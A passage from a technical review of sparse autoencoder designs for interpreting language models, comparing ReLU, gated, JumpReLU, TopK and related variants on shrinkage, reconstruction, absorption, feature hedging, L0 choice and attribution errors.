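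A half-space can isolate any single day on a circle, although Hindupur and colleagues list circular features as evidence against linear separability. Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and an encoder row points at Wednesday. The reading is 1 on Wednesday and 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday, so a boundary at 0.8 isolates Wednesday. A ReLU latent with that boundary outputs only 0.2 on Wednesday, while a JumpReLU latent can output the full 1 because its separate threshold corrects the size.

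A single half-space cannot isolate a year in the middle of a helix. The year lies halfway between the points one turn before and after it, so any half-space that covers the year also covers at least one of those points. Bhalla and colleagues found that most SAEs had some latents for the last digit of the year, which fire every ten years, and others for the decade. Half-spaces would produce this pattern if one turn of the helix were a decade, and the two kinds of latent could together identify a year.

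Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a curve when the same small group of latents is on along the whole curve and their directions span it. The alternatives are shattering, in which each latent covers its own stretch, and dilution, in which many latents cover overlapping stretches.

They first trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data in which each input was the sum of points from four out of 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best near K = 4 and less well at lower or higher K. Four of these shapes together span about ten dimensions on average, so even the best of these SAEs can't have fully captured them all.

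They then trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. On average across these designs, the SAEs showed dilution, meaning they needed many more latents to reconstruct a curve than the number of dimensions it spans. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number of active latents vary, but this did not produce capture.

Bhalla and colleagues also mapped which latent fired most strongly at points around the circle of days. They say the TopK map shows separation by angle and the L1-trained SAE's map shows separation by straight boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues predicted. These maps are weak evidence about receptive fields, because the strongest ReLU latent at any point is the one with the largest pre-activation, which Top-1 would also select. A map of the strongest latents therefore has the cells of a power diagram under either activation function, and differences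 between the maps may come from the encoders' biases.

Bhalla and colleagues also found evidence against the claim that different designs uncover different concepts. When they compared the SAEs' codes only for inputs on a particular curve, the codes were closely aligned, even though individual latents differed a lot between SAEs. The designs seem to divide the same shape in different ways, and researchers may have to study groups of latents to see that shape. Grouping latents by which ones tend to fire together, or to exclude one another, recovered known curves such as temperature, while comparing decoder directions did not.

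### When concepts occur together

SpaDE did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B than in the 2025 experiments. It explained about 62% of the variance, while the other designs above explained at least 84%. Training may partly explain this, but Bhalla and colleagues give a more basic reason.

Suppose an activation vector is the sum of a part for the day and a part for the temperature. With seven days and ten temperatures, an encoder based on directions can use 17 latents, one for each value, and add two of them to represent any combination. A prototype near the data has to represent a particular combination, such as a cold Wednesday, rather than Wednesday alone, so covering every combination takes 70 prototypes. Bhalla and colleagues prove a version of this for two concepts in perpendicular subspaces. If the second concept always contributes at least a certain length, every prototype near the data is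 at least about that far from the first concept's own curve.

Half-spaces suit this case much better. If features add up and interfere little with one another, every input that contains a given feature strongly enough has a high reading along that feature's direction, whatever else it contains. A hyperplane can separate these inputs from the rest even though they don't form a cluster. TopK fits less well, because other strong features can push a latent out of the top K. The best shape for a receptive field therefore depends on whether the concepts exclude one another, as in the 2025 experiments, or occur in combination, as superposition assumes.

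## How much of the gain comes from corrected magnitudes

At the same L0, gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs reconstruct activations better than ReLU SAEs and avoid most shrinkage. Taking the L1 penalty off the magnitudes makes them more accurate, but it also changes what the rest of the SAE learns, including its directions, and either change could improve reconstruction. To separate these effects, researchers have corrected the magnitudes of trained ReLU SAEs, which closes only part of the reconstruction gap.

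### A measure of shrinkage

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage with the relative reconstruction bias, γ, instead of Wright and Sharkey's length ratio. γ is the single number that minimizes the average squared error when every reconstruction is divided by it. An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and shrinkage lowers γ below 1.

To calculate γ, multiply every reconstruction by m = 1/γ. The average squared error is then

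m²A − 2mB + C

where A is the average of ‖x̂‖², B is the average of x̂·x and C is the average of ‖x‖². This is smallest at m = B/A, so

γ = A/B

Suppose every input x has length 1 and an SAE always returns 0.8x. Then A = 0.64, B = 0.8 and γ = 0.8. The unbiased SAE in the earlier example misses 20% of the squared length, so A and B are both 0.8 and γ is 1.

A uniform bias costs less than one might expect. If an unbiased SAE captures a share R of the squared length, and we multiply all its reconstructions by γ, the share it fails to capture becomes

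1 − R + R(1 − γ)²

For R = 0.8 and γ = 0.77, the error rises only from 20% to 24%.

γ is a single number for the whole SAE, so latents that are too strong can cancel out latents that are too weak. Wieciech and colleagues fitted a separate slope to each latent and found medians of about 2 to 3 in their sign-aware gated SAEs, compared with 1.00 for AbsTopK. They attribute the difference to how the learned dead zone selects latents, not to L1 shrinkage.

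### Matched runs on Gemma-7B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues published γ for dozens of SAEs trained on Gemma-7B. The table pairs ReLU and gated SAEs from the residual stream at layer 20. The ReLU SAEs have 196,608 latents and the gated ones 131,072, which roughly equalises the training compute.

| Encoder | L0 | Live latents | γ | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10.4 | 93% | 0.77 | 91.9% |
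| Gated | 10.0 | 97% | 1.00 | 96.7% |
| ReLU | 16.0 | 99% | 0.81 | 94.5% |
| Gated | 15.6 | 98% | 1.00 | 97.7% |
| ReLU | 27.8 | 88% | 0.88 | 97.2% |
| Gated | 28.0 | 99% | 1.00 | 98.5% |
| ReLU | 124.8 | 12% | 1.00 | 97.7% |
| Gated | 123.4 | 100% | 1.01 | 99.6% |

In the sparsest pair, the ReLU reconstructions raised the language model's cross-entropy loss by 1.39 and the gated ones by 0.56. A gated SAE with an L0 of 12.3 recovered as much loss as the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 27.8. Shrinkage is worst in the sparsest ReLU SAEs, as expected, because they have the largest λ. At the attention output of the same layer, γ rose from 0.72 at an L0 of 10.8 to 0.90 at an L0 of 330.

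Both SAEs in the last pair have almost no bias, yet the gated SAE still does better. This is weak evidence about directions, because the ReLU SAE had only about 24,000 live latents.

Some ReLU SAEs had a γ well above 1, meaning that their reconstructions were too large. Most of these had trained badly and had few live latents. One at layer 20 had a γ of 2.18 with 9% of its latents alive, and one at layer 6 had a γ of 1.61 with 5% alive. A few gated SAEs with very small penalties also made reconstructions that were too large, one of them with a γ of 2.56.

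A γ near 1 therefore does not guarantee a good SAE. At layer 20, a ReLU SAE with 3% of its latents alive had a γ of 0.95 and recovered 90.7% of the loss at an L0 of 25. The healthier ReLU SAE in the table had more shrinkage but recovered 97.2% at an L0 of 28.

### Correcting a finished ReLU autoencoder

In the most direct test, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze ReLU SAEs trained on the one-layer model from their ablations, then added a learned scale and shift for each latent. These changed the latent's magnitude but not the inputs on which it fired. The result has the architecture of a gated SAE but keeps the ReLU SAE's encoder and decoder directions.

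Unlike Wright and Sharkey's multipliers, the shift can restore the constant that the L1 penalty subtracts. The correction removed the shrinkage, but the frontier improved only a little, and a large gap to the fully trained gated SAEs remained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from learning better directions. The test also froze the biases that determine when each latent fires, so better-placed boundaries may account for some of the remaining gap.

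The refitting test from Gao and colleagues keeps the on/off code and the decoder fixed. It gives the magnitudes even more freedom, because each one can be adjusted separately for every input. Refitting raised the magnitudes on average in ReLU SAEs, while the changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and had no consistent direction.

Refitting improved both the squared error and the language model's predictions, but it closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. Refitted magnitudes give the lowest squared error possible for a given decoder and set of active latents, so the rest of the gap must come from the decoder or from which latents fire. Even the gain from refitting overstates the role of shrinkage, because refitting also corrects other errors, as it did in Bal's test.

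Refitting helped much more in Bal's toy network, perhaps because the SAE had only 32 features to learn and its directions were already nearly right.

Shrinkage during training could distort the decoder directions. The gradient of the squared error with respect to d_i is −2f_i(x − x̂). If the other active latents output too little, x − x̂ still contains part of their features, and gradient descent tilts d_i towards those features. The decoder directions of features that often occur together would then mix, and correcting the magnitudes afterwards would not separate them. The tests above don't establish that this happens, but the gated ablations are consistent with it, since letting the decoder train on shrunken outputs made the frontier worse.

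### Keeping the decoder and replacing the encoder

To compare decoders alone, Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the trained encoders and found codes by inference-time optimisation. They used gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm that adds one direction at a time and adjusts the magnitudes as it goes, until it reaches a chosen number of latents. It doesn't always find the best code, but it is much better at finding one than a one-step encoder.

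With this algorithm, gated decoders had a small advantage at most sparsity levels. The best ReLU decoder was about as good as the best gated one, but it came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, while the gated decoder came from one with an L0 of about 20. ReLU decoders trained at an L0 of around 100 gave better codes with 10 latents than decoders trained at an L0 of 10.

A ReLU SAE can therefore learn good directions if its penalty is small, but too many of its latents are then active. Increasing the penalty to turn them off makes the directions worse. A gated SAE can learn comparable directions while staying sparse.

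Gao and colleagues found something similar with a smaller change to the encoder. Training a ReLU SAE with a small L1 penalty and applying TopK or a fixed threshold afterwards was sometimes better than training with a larger penalty that gave the same L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that removing weak activations this way might close some of the gap between ReLU and gated SAEs.

The encoder also matters. Replacing it with gradient pursuit helped gated SAEs less than it helped ReLU SAEs, so the gated encoder was already producing codes closer to the best ones for its decoder. This difference remained when the ReLU SAE had its own learned scale and shift, so shrinkage doesn't fully explain it.

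### Comparisons at equal L0

Several groups compared the newer designs in 2024, and Karvonen and colleagues added a larger comparison in 2025.

| Comparison | Model | Latents | Reconstruction at equal L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gated paper | Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | Up to 131,072, with 50% more for ReLU | Gated beats ReLU at nearly every site |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 32,768 | TopK is comparable to gated and beats ProLU and ReLU |
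| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU paper | Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | JumpReLU beats gated and equals or slightly beats TopK |
| Bussmann and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 12,288 | BatchTopK beats TopK and JumpReLU |
| Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | BatchTopK beats TopK and JumpReLU on squared error |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | About 65,000 | Below an L0 of 100, from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, ReLU |

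ReLU does worst in every comparison that includes it, but the order of the others is less certain. JumpReLU matches or beats TopK in one comparison and does worse in another. Each 2024 paper ranked its own new design at or near the top, and unequal tuning may have contributed.

The choice of metric can change the ranking too. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at every K that Bussmann and colleagues tried, but it preserved the language model's predictions better only at K = 16, while JumpReLU did better at K = 32 and K = 64. Gao and colleagues found that TopK's advantage over earlier designs was larger on the language model's predictions than on squared error.

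Bussmann and colleagues also object that the JumpReLU paper directly compared SAEs with noticeably different L0. The objection is fair for its interpretability ratings, which used the SAEs closest to an L0 of 20, 75 or 150. It matters less for the reconstruction results, which the JumpReLU researchers plotted as curves against L0.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the differences largely disappeared at L0 values between 100 and 500, but two designs with ReLU encoders still performed worse. These were the L1-trained ReLU SAE and p-annealing, which gradually changes the penalty from L1 towards L0 during training.

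In 2026, Wieciech and colleagues built a hybrid SAE that selected latents by AbsTopK's ranking but computed their magnitudes as a sign-aware gated SAE does. On Pythia-1B's MLP output at an L0 of 64, the hybrid had a squared error of 0.0400, compared with 0.0375 for the full sign-aware design. Gated magnitudes alone did not reproduce the full design's performance, but dead latents may explain the difference, since 40% of the hybrid's latents were dead, compared with 0.8% of the full design's.

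### Interpretability ratings

Human ratings of how interpretable the latents are have not improved as much as reconstruction has. In the gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raters judge the interpretability of 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than ReLU latents (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). The researchers conclude only that gated latents are at least comparable. The raters concentrated on the inputs that activated each latent most strongly, so the study could easily have missed differences in weak activations, where a separate threshold should help.

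For the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed five raters examples from the full range of activations. The raters made 405 judgments of latents from gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and the three designs received similar ratings.

They also ran an automated test on 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values, so it depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as when. JumpReLU scored slightly higher than gated on average, but scores varied much more among latents of the same design. The language model made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, so the test doesn't show how well they apply to new text.

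Gao and colleagues found a clearer difference between TopK and ReLU using an automated method that explains a latent by short patterns of tokens. At a similar L0, the explanations for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, and at least 0.9 times the precision. Recall is the share of a latent's firings that its explanation predicts. Because the test ignores magnitudes, the improvement must come from when the latents fire. Gao and colleagues attribute it to TopK removing weak, spurious activations.

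### Probing and other downstream tests

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a known concept, such as the language of a text, from an SAE's latents. Gao and colleagues trained probes on one latent at a time for 61 tasks, and TopK generally scored better than ReLU. Each probe took the latent's pre-activation as input, and training set the probe's scale and cutoff, so neither shrinkage nor a badly placed threshold in the SAE could affect the score. TopK's advantage must therefore come from better encoder directions, which agrees with the result of the rescale-and-shift test.

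Karvonen and colleagues found only small differences between designs on a similar test. The highest scores with one latent came from wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200, even though ReLU had the worst reconstructions. But ReLU did worse than every other design on several other tests. One of them, RAVEL, checks whether changing a few latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without altering related facts, such as the language spoken in Paris. Two more, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), check whether deleting a few latents removes one concept from a classifier's input and leaves others alone.

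Some of that evidence now looks weak. Chanin (2026) audited these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

Chanin also scored one JumpReLU SAE five times with different random seeds to estimate how far apart two single scores must be before the difference exceeds random variation. The minimum difference was 0.004 for RAVEL's overall score, 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for SAEBench's original probing test with one latent. It was only 0.004 for a newer probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

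Results also vary with the random seed used in training. Chanin trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka design from three seeds each and could distinguish them with confidence on only 7 of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. Chanin did not compare gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs in this way, but small differences between them on downstream tests deserve little weight when they come from one training run each. The evidence that all three reconstruct better than ReLU SAEs is much stronger than the evidence that any one of them is more useful than the others.

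### How much the on/off code carries alone

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of language models in which most weights are zero, argues that a full explanation of an SAE latent must cover how strongly it fires as well as when, unless researchers claim that the strength doesn't matter. One way to test that claim is to replace the magnitudes with constants.

If a latent's correct magnitude has mean μ and variance σ² when it is on, always outputting μ leaves an average squared error of σ², out of a mean squared magnitude of μ² + σ². In the earlier toy case, where readings had mean 2 and variance 0.25 when the feature was on, that error is about 6% of the total. A latent that fires above 1 and always outputs 2 has a mean squared error of about 0.23 there, counting misses, compared with 0.99 for the ReLU latent with the same threshold, so a constant is better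 than a badly shrunken measurement. But if the standard deviation is as large as the mean, a constant loses half of the total.

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders whose active latents always output 1. The encoder selects latents by TopK and sets every positive value to 1, so each latent adds the same vector to the output whenever it is active. Most experiments used skip-transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input and include a direct linear path between the two.

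The binary versions explained less of the variance and did more damage to the language model's predictions at the same K. They still worked well enough for some purposes. The table gives probing accuracy for skip-transcoders on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model.

| Layer | Ordinary magnitudes | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| 9 | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| 18 | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| 27 | 74.7% | 76.4% |

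Quirke and colleagues write that, until they fine-tuned both kinds of transcoder, the binary ones did worse at probing. These figures are from before fine-tuning, yet the binary transcoders score higher at three of the four layers, with standard errors as large as 3.5 points. The on/off code seems to carry most of what a probe needs to detect concepts, while accurate reconstruction also requires magnitudes.

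Removing the magnitudes did not clearly make the codes easier to interpret. On SmolLM2-135M, binary latents matched or beat ordinary ones when every latent counted equally, but often did worse when latents were weighted by how often they fired. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary latents scored higher with both weightings. On one of the two tests, they scored 0.88 against 0.78 unweighted and 0.80 against 0.66 weighted.

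The weighted scores were worse on the smaller model because some binary latents fired on a very large share of tokens and had no clear meaning. Quirke and colleagues suggest that these latents had taken on information that ordinary latents carry in their weak activations. They do not recommend binary codes for most purposes and instead propose mixing binary and continuous latents, since some concepts are matters of degree and others are not.

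## Detection errors that remain

An SAE can measure every active latent accurately and still activate the wrong latents. The reconstruction may even be perfect, so γ is 1 and refitting the magnitudes changes nothing, but the on/off code will still mislead anyone who uses it to work out what the network represents. Several of these errors lower the training loss, so better optimisation doesn't remove them.

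### Too few active latents

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and compare designs over a range of values. *Sparse but Wrong* (David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso) argues that L0 has a right value, and that below it latents blend features that tend to occur together.

In a simple example, two perpendicular features each have strength 1. The first is on alone in 40% of inputs, both are on in another 40%, and neither is on in the remaining 20%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input.

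| Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Error, first feature alone | Error, both features | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | Second feature | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Mix of the two, 0.6 to 0.4 | Second feature | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| First feature | Equal mix of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row has the correct directions and the largest error. The second, the paper's example of a mixture, has a lower error. The third has an even lower error and is a case of absorption, the fault described next. The paper also proves a general version of this result for TopK. If some inputs contain more than K features, tilting an active latent slightly towards a feature that was left out lowers the average error, so training moves away from the correct directions even if it starts there.

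Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five perpendicular features, each on for 40% of inputs, which makes the true L0 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. Another SAE started from the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, and its latents for the other four features picked up a component of the first. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative component. In the same way, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

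When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them. The proof doesn't predict this, or the negative components, because in the proof the same tilt helps whenever two features occur together. The mismatch is probably because the proof leaves out the decoder bias. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so a latent only needs to correct for that feature being more or less common than usual when the latent is on.

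In a larger toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, every latent of an SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features together. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions. The trained SAE would therefore look better on a sparsity-fidelity plot despite its incorrect latents, which weakens the comparisons in the previous section wherever L0 is low.

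The damage can also be hard to undo. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still gave the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. He and colleagues lowered K during training, which is the safer direction, though they did so for a different reason.

To find a suitable L0 without knowing the true features, the paper averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that share an unwanted component point in more similar directions. For example, if two otherwise perpendicular latents each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same third feature, their cosine with each other is 0.09 instead of 0. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The JumpReLU SAEs also came close to an L0 of 11 across a wide range of sparsity coefficients, without being given a target L0.

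The next test used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and accuracy on more than 100 probing tasks peaked at about the same L0. Most public SAEs in the paper's survey have an L0 below 100.

A high L0 hurt JumpReLU SAEs less than BatchTopK SAEs on the probing tasks. In a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed cleaner than at an L0 of 200 and others seemed more mixed, as if the shared threshold were too high for some latents and too low for others. This fits the paper's view that separate thresholds help at a high L0, although the two designs also differed in training loss.

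The similarity measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at choosing an exact value, because its curve can be nearly flat above the right L0. It also requires training an SAE at each L0 tested. Adjusting L0 automatically during training worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. It fell from 11 to about 7.6 when the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 toy features.

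Other tests favour a lower L0. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for Gemma Scope latents that detect a word's first letter. The best single latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Latents in sparser SAEs missed more of the matching words, and those in denser SAEs fired on more of the wrong words.

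### Absorption

One of those latents, in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fires instead. The "starts with S" component of its decoder direction is about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that property.

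Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They confirmed that the "starts with S" component matters by estimating how removing each latent's output would affect the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The "short" latent had by far the largest effect, which disappeared once they removed that component from the latent's direction.

Absorption lets the autoencoder encode an input with one fewer active latent. Let the perpendicular unit vectors p and c be the directions of the general and specific features, and let "short" be p + c. The table compares two ways to encode it.

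| Latents on | Magnitudes | Squared error | L1 penalty | L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for p and one for c | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2λ | 2λ |
| One for (p + c)/√2 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41λ | λ |

Absorption cuts the L1 penalty by 29% and the L0 penalty by half. Replacing L1 with L0 stops the penalty from shrinking magnitudes, but training still favors absorption, and in this example favors it more strongly. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but if the general latent stays off, another latent can take its place among the K and reduce the reconstruction error elsewhere.

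A one-step encoder can easily produce this code. An encoder row of p − c gives 1 when only the general feature is present and 0 when both are, so the general latent turns off exactly when the specific one turns on. TopK can produce the code without the negative component. In the last row of the earlier table, where the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, the mixed latent outranks the general one whenever both features are present.

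Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four perpendicular features and an L1-trained SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature appeared only alongside another, its latent learned the sum of the two directions, and the other feature's latent stopped firing when both were present.

Chanin et al. found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. These included hundreds of SAEs from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, and L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained themselves on smaller models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latents do not activate at all and a single other latent has a dominant effect.

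An L0 penalty can also favour the opposite error, in which a general latent fires and the specific ones are missing. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption as well. They consider k active features from one family, each the sum of a shared direction of length 1 and a direction of its own of length α. Using one latent per feature costs kλ and leaves no error. A single latent for the shared direction costs λ and leaves a squared error of kα². The single latent is therefore cheaper when

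λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and two active features, the change comes at λ = 0.5. TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

### Feature hedging

Absorption requires enough latents to represent both features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) study SAEs with too few latents, which almost certainly include those trained on language models. In these SAEs, a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

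Suppose an SAE has one latent, for a feature that is on alone in 30% of inputs and together with a second feature in another 10%. If the latent points along the first feature, the average squared error is 0.100. Adding 0.3 of the second feature's direction for every 1 of the first lowers the error to 0.070. A larger sparsity penalty doesn't discourage this, because the latent still fires on the same inputs.

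Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, while absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. Hedging can occur between correlated features even if they don't form a hierarchy, and it distorts both a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction. *Sparse but Wrong* describes the mixing caused by a low L0 as another form of hedging, in which too few latents can be active on each input, rather than too few existing in total.

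To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been partly representing features that the new ones could represent, the old latents' decoder directions should move along the new latents' directions. They subtracted the movement expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

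BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than L1 SAEs. The L1 penalty can discourage mixing two positively correlated features that each also occur alone, because the mixed latent would fire on extra inputs. Removing the penalty to get accurate magnitudes may therefore also remove some protection against hedging.

A narrower SAE has less absorption but more hedging. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off internally. Their first few latents must reconstruct the input without the others, which encourages a general latent to fire even when a specific one is available. But those first latents form a very narrow SAE, so they hedge more. *Feature Hedging* reports that adjusting the loss weight of each nested portion gives a better balance, though both faults remain. On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on measures of latent quality, while Matching Pursuit SAEs had the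 best reconstructions.

Two other proposals change the training objective. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to losses computed separately for each input, and adds a term that favors consistent selection of latents across a batch. It reports less absorption and less splitting of general latents into specific ones, without reducing reconstruction accuracy. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts word co-occurrence patterns in the training text. This reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and improved several other scores.

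### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the designs on Gemma 2 9B and found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many of these latents as TopK SAEs, or fewer. At a cutoff of 1% of tokens, gated SAEs often had more such latents than JumpReLU SAEs, especially when L0 was high.

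Very frequent latents made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary, or fewer than 79 of about 131,000 latents, but they make up a larger share of the latents active on each token. If an SAE had 70 of them, they would account for at least 7 of the active latents on an average token, out of an average total (L0) below 100.

Latents that fired often tended to be harder to interpret than others, though frequent firing isn't an error in itself, because some properties of text are common. These latents became more interpretable in sparser SAEs and almost disappeared in the sparsest ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not establish what these latents represent.

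The penalties probably explain part of the difference between designs. An L0 penalty adds the same λ whether a latent fires at size 10 or 0.1, and TopK adds no penalty in either case. The gated loss penalizes the gate's pre-activation, which is usually larger when the latent fires strongly, so a latent that fires strongly on many tokens incurs a large penalty.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to JumpReLU's loss could remove these latents, but saw no obvious way to do the same for TopK. They also warned that such a change might reduce JumpReLU's reconstruction quality to that of gated SAEs. If so, part of JumpReLU's lead over the gated design depends on latents that are hard to interpret. Gemma Scope 2 later used a frequency penalty to remove these latents from JumpReLU SAEs.

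### Noise in the selection

A latent just above its threshold can switch off after a tiny change in its pre-activation. Baker and Li studied an extreme case in variational SAEs, which add random noise to the pre-activations before selecting latents. Their SAEs, trained on a one-layer language model, had 2,048 latents, with about 256 on per input. They encoded each activation vector twice with fresh noise, then divided the number of latents on in both passes by the number on in either. Identical sets of latents score 1, and two random sets of 256 score about 0.067.

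| Starting noise (standard deviation) | Overlap, TopK | Overlap, BatchTopK | Overlap, JumpReLU | L0, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 122 |
| 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 203 |
| 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 331 |
| 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 268 |
| 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 269 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 270 |

The smallest amount of noise reduced the variance that TopK explained from 90% to 75%, and the largest reduced it to 25%. In a TopK SAE without noise, the typical gap between the last reading kept and the first one rejected was 0.0001, hundreds of times smaller than the smallest amount of noise. This explains why latents near the cutoff swap ranks, but the noise also reordered the rest of the ranking. In one TopK SAE with a starting noise of 0.22, 71% of the latents selected in a noisy pass would not have been selected without noise.

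JumpReLU codes were more stable, probably because noise in one latent's reading can't push another latent out of the code. But JumpReLU's sparsity missed its target, an L0 of 256. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell well below the target. Baker and Li explain that the noise pushed readings below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At the next-highest noise level, L0 overshot the target by almost 30%.

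Settings with similarly stable codes differed in reconstruction accuracy. Among the seven JumpReLU settings with an L0 between 240 and 320, some of which are not in the table, the overlap stayed between 0.71 and 0.72 while the variance explained ranged from 68% to 79%. Noise in the magnitudes could account for the difference.

These SAEs were trained with noise throughout, and an eighth of their latents were on at once, so the figures don't measure how an ordinary, sparser SAE responds to a small disturbance. Baker and Li suggest that anyone who wants a random code add the noise to the on/off decision, train on the average result, and compute magnitudes separately, but they have not tested this.

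### Attribution across a jump

The jumps at region boundaries also cause problems for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path. For a continuous function, the total equals the change in the output, but this no longer holds when the path crosses a jump.

When the reading of a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 rises from 0 to 3, its output also rises by 3. The gradient is 0 until the reading reaches 1 and 1 from there on, so the gradient-based method attributes a change of only 2. Smaller steps don't help, because the gradient is already correct on both sides of the jump. In general, the method misses the jump, whose size is the threshold θ. A ReLU latent with the same firing boundary would output 2, so the attribution brings back the shrinkage that the separate threshold removed.

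Wieciech and colleagues measured median jumps in sign-aware gated SAEs large enough that a path from zero to a latent's typical magnitude would miss up to about two thirds of the change.

With TopK, the method can also miss a latent switching off. Suppose K = 1, and one latent's reading stays at 4 while another's rises from 0 to 6. The second latent replaces the first when its reading passes 4. The second latent's output rises from 0 to 6, but the gradients account for only 2 of that increase. They account for none of the first latent's drop from 4 to 0.

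Researchers can avoid missing the jump at the threshold by applying integrated gradients after the encoder. Chanin and colleagues did this to detect absorption, estimating the effect of reducing a latent's output to zero. The decoder is linear and the rest of the language model has no jumps, so the estimate doesn't miss any. The problem returns when someone traces how a latent in one layer affects a latent in a later layer, because the effect passes through the second encoder. Setting the first latent to zero and running the model again captures the jump, but it takes a separate run for every latent tested. The alternative is to find where the integration path crosses each threshold and add the missing θ there.
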